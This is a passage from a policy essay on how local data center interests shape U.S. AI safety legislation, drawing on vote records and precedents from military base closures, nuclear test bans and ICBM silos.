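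On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted for removal. Once the deal with Blackburn had failed, supporters of the freeze gained nothing by voting for it, so the result overstates how many senators had opposed the idea. Blackburn was defending a local industry, as the distributive theory would predict, but that industry wanted protection from AI.

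### How members from data center states voted

The table uses the public record to roughly compare five states with large data center markets by how their members of Congress voted. The House votes were on the whole budget bill, and the Senate votes were on the freeze alone.

| State | House Republicans, May 2025 | House Democrats, May 2025 | Senators, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 5 for the bill | 5 against | Both voted to remove the freeze |
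| Texas | 25 for | 12 against | Both voted to remove it |
| Georgia | 9 for | 5 against | Both voted to remove it |
| Ohio | 9 for, 1 against | 5 against | Both voted to remove it |
| Arizona | 5 for, 1 absent | 2 against | Both voted to remove it |

Party predicts every House vote in the table except that of Warren Davidson of Ohio. Democrats from northern Virginia, where data centers pay for much of local government, voted like Democrats from places without them. The Senate votes were nearly unanimous, so they can't show any effect of local investment either.

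Pallone's committee amendment is more useful because it concerned only the freeze, so Republicans could have voted for it without rejecting Trump's tax cuts. None did, though voting for it would still have meant defying party leaders.

Some members who had voted for the freeze later campaigned for local control of data centers. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, ran advertisements in 2026 saying, "I believe you should decide on data centers, not Washington." Ashley Hinson, who was running for the Senate in Iowa, said local governments should make these decisions. Barrett and Hinson could reply that they had voted for a large budget bill, not for every line in it. That defense is weaker for John James of Michigan, who gave his position on data centers in 2026 as "Number one, local control," because he had also voted in committee to keep the freeze.

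After the defeat, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill in late 2025 but left it out, so members cast no recorded vote on it there. In December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of those laws but leave states their authority over data center infrastructure. The White House sent Congress a similar framework the following March.

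These exemptions suggest that fights over data center sites influenced national AI policy by making it risky for Republicans to threaten local control. But the exemptions protected zoning boards, while the White House kept trying to override state laws on AI development. Data center opponents may have made preemption easier to pass by getting their own issue exempted.

### State moratoriums and safety laws

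Governors of both parties had begun to toughen their positions on data centers by August 2026, according to ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026). Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had promoted AI investment beside a Republican senator a year earlier, signed an order that month setting strict conditions for data center permits. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York went further, ordering a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers while the state writes standards for them.

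New York also has a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, but Hochul signed it before she ordered the moratorium, so the moratorium can't have caused it. Both may reflect the state government's willingness to regulate technology companies.

Texas has restricted some harmful uses of AI but has no frontier safety law. Hinojosa has called for a moratorium on data centers until the legislature, which meets in January 2027, can pass restrictions. That session will also take up the sales tax exemption, so legislators will have several ways to respond to angry voters before they consider a rule for AI models.

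In 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, a statewide construction moratorium. MultiState reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills said she supported a moratorium in principle but objected that the bill had no exemption for a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, where people wanted the jobs and tax revenue. The veto is the clearest recent example of a host region defending AI investment, and it fits the idea that such a region has the most influence when its economy is small and a project would make a visible difference.

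However, the bill would have stopped construction in Jay, while a law requiring audits of frontier models would not. Maine is not among the three states with a frontier safety law, and its dispute over data centers has continued separately from that issue. Four Maine communities voted for limits on data centers in November, and the incoming governor, Pingree, supports a moratorium.

California, New York and Illinois are the only three states with frontier safety laws, and in 2026 voters or officials in each acted against data centers. But California and New York adopted their laws before most of that year's fights over data center sites. Illinois adopted its law in 2026, so local anger could have helped it pass, though the law follows the California and New York model. Ohio held more than half of November's local measures on data centers and has no frontier safety law.

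### A study that would settle the matter

A researcher could test the effect of AI investment by comparing legislative districts where a large project won approval with districts where a developer canceled one. Bahar and Wright used the same kind of comparison to study jobs. A third group of similar districts with no proposal would help separate the effect of a finished data center from that of a fight over one.

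The study should use only votes on safety regulation as its outcome, such as votes on mandatory audits or a government power to block an AI release. It should exclude votes on zoning, electricity charges, chip exports and budget bills, and treat votes on preemption separately.

| District | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approved | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Project canceled | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
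| No proposal | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

Support rose by 5 points even where nobody proposed a data center, so a national trend probably explains most of the rise in districts where a developer canceled a project. The difference-in-differences estimate is that approval lowered support by 8 points relative to cancellation. These results would favor the view that AI investment creates defenders. If support instead rose by 12 points in both the approved and canceled groups, the fights over projects would be creating supporters of safety regulation. If support changed by the same amount in all three groups, location would matter little.

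The reason for each cancellation matters because a community that defeats a developer may already have distrusted AI companies more than its neighbors did. The fairest comparisons would use projects that failed for reasons unrelated to local politics, such as a lost tenant or a shortage of transformers. Researchers should also record whether a change came from a legislator switching sides or from a new member, since most of the shift in the shale districts came from new members.

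Congress may have too few districts for this study. With 40 districts in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 points between the groups on a single vote. With 300 in each group, the gap would fall to about 8 points, but only state legislatures have enough districts for that. Several states, including Texas and California, also redrew their House districts for 2026, so some members' districts now contain different data centers than when they voted in 2025.

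Researchers also have few votes to study. Neither Congress nor most state legislatures have held a floor vote on a comprehensive frontier safety bill. California's legislators voted on SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, but the second bill was much weaker, so a member who supported only that one had not necessarily changed her mind. Until there are more votes, researchers could ask legislators the same questions about audits and blocked releases every year, starting before developers announce their next sites.

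## Which safety rules would cost host regions, and how earlier limits passed

A host region has a reason to resist a safety law only if the law would cost it something. Most proposals to restrain frontier AI apply to companies and their models, so any local loss depends on how a company responds, such as by buying fewer servers or abandoning a half-built data center campus. Nobody has measured such losses, because most of these rules don't exist yet. The estimates here are mostly inferred from how each rule would work and how host regions earn money.

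### What six rules would cost

The six rules are published safety plans, outside audits, a power to block releases, a cap on training computing power, a construction moratorium and chip export controls. The last two could both reduce the computing power available for training frontier models, though they are not safety regulation.

Writing a safety plan takes an AI company some staff time. The county that hosts its servers would lose nothing, because the county's income depends on the value of the equipment. Chip factories would get the same orders. The headquarters city has slightly more at stake, since the people who write the plan work there. Fines under state laws such as California's SB 53 are small for large AI companies.

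Audits cost more. If an annual audit costs $10 million, a developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for annual audits, $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would pay about 3 percent of its AI budget for them. A developer that spends ten times as much would pay 0.3 percent. Neither would be likely to cancel a campus because of that cost. Some of the money would stay in the developer's headquarters city, because auditors would probably want offices near the companies they examine.

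A power to block releases, such as the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, could be far more expensive for a company, which earns nothing from a model it can't sell. The company could meanwhile use its servers to run older models. Loudoun County, Virginia, would still collect its $41.5 million a year on every $1 billion of servers, whether or not they were in use. The county would lose money only if repeated orders led the company or its investors to buy fewer servers. The headquarters city would be hurt sooner, through lower revenue and less hiring.

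The cost to host regions of a cap on training computing power depends on its form. If Congress limited the computing used to train each model, a company could use its remaining chips to serve customers or train smaller models, and a host county might be unaffected. If Congress limited the country's total, companies would buy fewer servers, and chip factories would lose orders. If the cap cut a planned $1 billion server purchase by a fifth, the host county would lose $8.3 million a year in expected tax revenue at Loudoun's rate. Places that depend on a single AI campus are more exposed to such a cap than Loudoun is.

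A construction moratorium most harms places still waiting for a project, such as Jay, Maine. A county with finished data centers might benefit, because a shortage would make them more valuable. But the Sanders bill would also stop upgrades, and servers lose value quickly. If $1 billion of servers lost a fifth of their original value each year and the owner couldn't replace them, Loudoun's annual tax revenue from them would fall from $41.5 million to $16.6 million in three years.

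Export controls on chips cost data center counties nothing, and these counties might gain if chips that would have gone abroad became cheaper at home. Chip towns have conflicting interests. Micron wanted tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, while toolmakers such as Applied Materials stood to lose sales in China.

| Rule | Likely loss to a data center county | Likely loss to a chip factory town | Likely loss to a headquarters city | Basis |
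|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | None | None | Staff time and small fines | Inference from state laws |
| Outside audits | None | None | A modest cost, partly offset by auditing jobs | Inference |
| Power to block a release | None at first, some if blocks are frequent | Some orders, if blocks are frequent | Revenue and hiring | Inference, though major developers opposed SB 1047, which had a similar ban |
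| Cap on training computing power | Little if the cap is per model, a lot if it is national | The same | Revenue, hiring and investment | Inference |
| Construction moratorium | Future revenue and building work, and current revenue if upgrades stop | Orders | Growth, as computing power runs short | Inference, except that people in Jay wanted their project |
| Chip export controls | None | Depends on who buys its chips and who competes with it | Foreign sales, where chip designers or toolmakers are based | Partly observed in company accounts and lobbying |

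If these inferences are right, the audits and release controls in the main safety bills of 2026 would do little economic harm to data center counties, while a national cap or a long moratorium would do much more. But a company can still tell a county that it will lose a campus because of an audit law, and residents can't easily check whether that's true. As in coal country, a member of Congress may be blamed for a loss that the law didn't cause.

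Congress has passed limits that hurt particular places before. Its experience with military bases, nuclear tests and land-based missiles shows several ways to deal with local resistance, all of which have drawbacks.

### How Congress closed military bases

In the 1960s the Pentagon closed hundreds of bases on its own authority, often with little thought for the towns around them. *Another BRAC Now* (Smith and Preble, 2018) says officials sometimes threatened to close a base to win a member of Congress's support on another subject. (Adam Smith was the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, and Christopher Preble worked at the libertarian Cato Institute.) Congress responded in 1977 with a law requiring long studies before any major closure. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains that opponents could challenge these studies in court.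 For the next decade, the Pentagon closed almost nothing.

Members of both parties knew that the military had bases it didn't need. But each had a strong reason to defend the base at home and little reason to attack anyone else's. In 1988 Congress gave the decision to an independent commission, and in 1990 it revised the process, known as BRAC (for base realignment and closure). From 1991 it worked as follows:

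1. The Secretary of Defense used published criteria to draw up a list of bases to close or shrink.
2. The commission held hearings, visited bases and changed the list where it disagreed.
3. The president accepted the whole list or sent it back.
4. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list. If it did nothing, the closures went ahead.

A member who wanted to save one base therefore had to persuade Congress to save all of them. The president had just approved the list and could veto the resolution. In practice, opponents would have needed two-thirds of both chambers, including 290 House members if everyone voted. The 1991 list had major bases in only about 24 districts.

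The House voted 381 to 43 against blocking the first list of base closures (Los Angeles Times, *House Vote Spells End for 86 Bases*) and 364 to 60 against blocking the 1991 list (Voteview, *102nd Congress > House > Vote 223*, 1991). Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* compared members who were about to lose a major base with all other members.

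| Vote | Members losing a base who supported the list | Other members who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| 1991 | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| 1995 | 61.9% | 83.1% |

Members losing a base were 21 to 29 percentage points less likely to support the closure list. This local effect was large, but it added no more than about ten votes against closure each time, so it never came close to changing the result.

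Most members with a base on the closure list still voted for the list, perhaps because they accepted a process that Congress had created to be fair. The others could vote no and tell constituents that they had fought for the base, knowing that the closures would still happen. Voters seem to have accepted this. Schwalbe found only three members who fought a local closure, ran for the House again and lost, all of them after the 1991 round.

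The first four rounds closed 97 of the country's 495 major bases and were due to eliminate about 107,000 civilian defense jobs, according to *Military Bases* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. A fifth round followed in 2005. Reilly and Coyne, economists whose research appears in Conversable Economist's *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025), put the total at more than a hundred major bases. Including smaller sites and partial closures, the total is 424, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025).

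The government also helped the workers and towns that lost out. GAO reported that a placement program had found other federal jobs for more than 23,000 defense employees, about one for every five jobs cut, though some had to move. Towns could get the land cheaply, or free, if they used it to create jobs. The Philadelphia Naval Shipyard had fewer than 8,000 workers in the early 1990s and closed in 1995. By 2013 companies on the site employed more than 10,000 people, Smith and Preble report. Austin turned an Air Force base into its new airport. But Smith and Preble were arguing for another round of closures, and they chose two large cities as examples. Philadelphia attracted a clothing company's headquarters, which would be harder for a remote town that had lost its only big employer.

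### Why no round has followed 2005

The 2005 round of base closures was expected to cost $21 billion but cost $35.1 billion, mostly because the Pentagon used it to construct new buildings. Congress had given up the right to change individual items, and it had little control over the cost. The Pentagon asked for another round in every budget from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018. Congress refused each time, and the Pentagon has not asked since 2017.

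Smith and Preble blame members of Congress who put local interests first. But members also had reason to doubt the Pentagon's figures. In 2017 it estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was unnecessary, but congressional auditors found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on. A later Pentagon report described the Navy and Marine Corps as mostly short of space.

Presidents could also weaken the process. After the 1995 commission voted to close two large Air Force depots in Texas and California, President Clinton tried to keep work going at both. GAO described considerable controversy over the depots two years later, when the Pentagon was asking for more rounds of closures.

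In 2018 Congress tried a voluntary version, which let governors propose bases in their own states for closure, with support from local governments. By April 2019 no state had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law was less than a year old, but one would expect little interest when a state would be giving up a base without other states doing the same.

### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

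During the Cold War, the United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, most of them in Nevada. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California designed the warheads, and a third laboratory, Sandia, did much of the engineering. A ban on testing would have taken away the work that the laboratories' scientists were hired to do.

The laboratories had influence beyond that of an important local employer such as a military base, because presidents and senators relied on them to know whether the weapons worked. When laboratory scientists warned that a ban would make the weapons less reliable, even a senator from a state with no laboratory had reason to listen.

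In 1963 President Kennedy gave up on a complete ban because he and the Soviets could not agree on how to monitor tests underground. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, supported this treaty on four conditions, which they called safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*:

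- an aggressive program of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better monitoring of other countries

Kennedy promised all four, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Tests moved underground, and in 1971 a Pentagon official said they had made two new missiles far more effective.

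President Carter tried again for a complete ban on nuclear tests in the late 1970s but never got a treaty. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010), a collection of declassified documents, describes how the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs opposed him because they wanted to develop new weapons and check that old ones still worked. *Banning nuclear tests*, an article by Kincade from the period, describes how the argument shifted from whether the United States could detect cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable, a subject on which the laboratories were the leading experts.

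The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, when Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill for energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator he wanted in Texas. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and asked for a way to keep the weapons reliable without testing.

Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programs, formed a small group with two members from each laboratory. The group proposed what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, described in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). Under the program, scientists would study the existing warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each laboratory got a major new project and its own supercomputer.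 Livermore's project was a giant laser, Los Alamos's was an X-ray machine for photographing imploding metal, and Sandia's was a complex for making tiny electronic systems. Nevada kept some experiments at the test site.

The group expected the program to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as testing, and to let the scientists keep their careers. In August 1995 Clinton endorsed a complete ban, citing assurances from the laboratory directors that the new program could replace testing. Reis was describing his own achievement, so he may overstate its merits, but laboratories that had resisted Carter were now giving Clinton technical support for a ban.

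Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, short of the two-thirds needed for approval. Senators had attached six safeguards, including a commitment to the stewardship program, and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with these conditions. But the laboratories gave it "lukewarm support at best", according to Burr. Henry Kissinger and two other former senior officials wrote that the program was too new for anyone to know whether it could replace testing. A Republican aide told Air & Space Forces Magazine that confusion about the program had turned into distrust and then into opposition to the treaty (*The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*).

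Party mattered more than local benefits. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia's main site, was gaining as much from the new program as any state, yet its Republican senator, Pete Domenici, voted no, while its Democratic senator, Jeff Bingaman, voted yes. Replacement work helped win the laboratories' cooperation with a halt that the president could maintain without the Senate, but it was not enough to win a two-thirds vote for a permanent ban.

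### The senators from the missile states

The Air Force keeps its nuclear intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos around three bases, in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. The bases are far from any large city, so they matter a great deal to the local economy. Senators from these states and a few others with related work formed the ICBM Coalition.

In the mid-2000s the Pentagon shut down a missile squadron in Montana. When the Obama administration began negotiating a new arms treaty with Russia in 2009, the coalition tried to prevent another closure. Its ten members, from both parties, asked that all 450 remaining missiles stay in place, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Inconsistency*. They saw no conflict between that request and a treaty.

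The New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including empty ones. According to *A New START* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 41 senators had made ratification depend on a plan to modernize American nuclear weapons even before Obama signed the treaty. That was more than the 34 needed to block it, so he promised large increases in spending on the weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. The senators from Montana and North Dakota, all Democrats, voted yes, while Wyoming's two Republicans voted no.

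The coalition then tried to shape how the Pentagon would carry out the treaty. It won a series of amendments to annual defense bills that limited the Pentagon's freedom to choose the size of the missile force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Removing Arbitrary Deployment Quotas for Nuclear Force Posture*. The Air Force kept 400 missiles in silos and the other 50 silos empty but "warm", meaning ready to hold missiles again. The number of deployed missiles fell by 11 percent, and none of the three bases closed.

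The Senate approved New START with the votes of most senators whose states had the silos, but the missile-state senators changed who would bear the burden of the cuts and made the cuts easier to reverse. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Letter to Trump on New START Expiration* (2026), and the silos remain. The United States could roughly double its land-based force from 400 warheads to 800 by refilling the silos and putting more warheads on existing missiles, although refilling the silos would probably take several years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

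### Whether compensation wins votes

Base towns and laboratories got help, but the government offered it everywhere at once, so neither case shows how much the help changed votes. A study of coal mining in Spain provides a better test. In 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's remaining coal mines and to offer miners early retirement and retraining. A national election followed in 2019.

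*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) uses difference-in-differences to show that the Socialists' vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in coal towns than in other towns. The gain is modest, but a government that closes an industry would normally expect to lose votes in the affected towns. Shale drilling, by comparison, moved American districts about 3 points toward the party that favored it.

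Interviews and further tests suggest that union support for the agreement produced the gain, according to *Political costs of phasing out coal may be fewer than expected*, a news article on the research. Miners heard about the agreement from people they already trusted, while people near America's new battery plants rarely had anyone they trusted to tell them about federal tax credits.

Spain's experience may not apply to an industry that is doing well. Its coal mines were already losing money, so the unions were choosing between a negotiated closure and a disorderly one. Bolet and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements are harder to reach where fossil fuels are more profitable. The election came too soon for voters to know whether the government would keep its promises. The study also measured support for a party, whereas an American sponsor would need the votes of individual members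 of Congress. Free permits for coal utilities helped win such votes for the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009.

### Using these devices for AI

A single vote on a whole package works best when the package hurts few members' districts. Each base-closure list hurt about two dozen districts, so the other 400 or so could let it pass. But 232 House districts have a data center planned or under construction, and a national cap on computing power might threaten projects in many of them. A commission could instead apply the limits only to the dozen or so campuses that train frontier models. Members from those districts would lose the vote, as members with bases on the closure lists did.

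Such a commission would face problems that BRAC did not. The government owned the bases and could leave them, whereas a private company could sue for the value of an idle campus. Companies could also move a training run from a restricted campus to an unrestricted one, so the commission would have to keep revising its list. Congress could not correct a bad item without rejecting the whole package. If the first package went badly, members might refuse to authorize another, as they have refused new BRAC rounds since 2005. Party leaders can also use a package to oppose regulation, as they did when they put the freeze on state AI laws into the 2025 tax bill.

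Compensating host counties would be fairly cheap. The county that lost a fifth of its expected servers would need $8.3 million a year. A fund could pay counties automatically, so that officials would not have to trust next year's Congress to approve the money. But data center companies would lose far more than the counties, and they are the ones that pay for lobbying and campaign advertisements. Voters also might not notice that a federal payment had replaced lost revenue in their county's budget, since most Loudoun voters don't believe that data centers have lowered their taxes.

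Replacement work could be government contracts to test models, find their weaknesses and study how to control them. Congress could place the testing centers in states that would lose construction. This might win over some researchers, as new machines helped win over weapons scientists. But the government was the weapons laboratories' only important customer and could match their old budget. Even $5 billion a year in such contracts would be less than 1 percent of the $750 billion that, by Bruce Schneier's figure, companies spend on American data centers. Paying frontier developers for safety research could also help them build more capable models, because the same knowledge may serve both purposes.

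Members of Congress from host regions would probably take the missile-state senators' approach in any negotiation over a cap. They might accept a limit on training if every existing campus could stay open and keep its chips. That would protect local tax revenue but make the limit fragile, because a company could put idle chips back to work in hours or days, whereas an empty silo takes years to refill. Inspectors would have to watch every large campus for as long as the cap lasted. Members could also demand something unrelated to their districts, such as preemption of state AI laws.

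Conditions on subsidies don't require Congress to take anything away. A state could limit its sales tax exemption to data centers whose owners publish a safety plan and pass an outside audit of any frontier model they train. The host county would then want the company to comply, because the county could lose the project if the company refused. The state would have to keep paying for the exemption, however expensive it became.

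The value of the subsidy limits what a government can ask in return. At about 2 percent of construction investment, incentives for a $10 billion campus would come to $200 million. A company might accept an audit for that amount, but probably not a limit on its most profitable model. It could also build in a state with fewer conditions, or run its frontier models in someone else's data centers. Enforcement is another weakness, since some Texas data centers broke the terms of their exemption and the federal government dropped its original conditions on Intel's chip grant.
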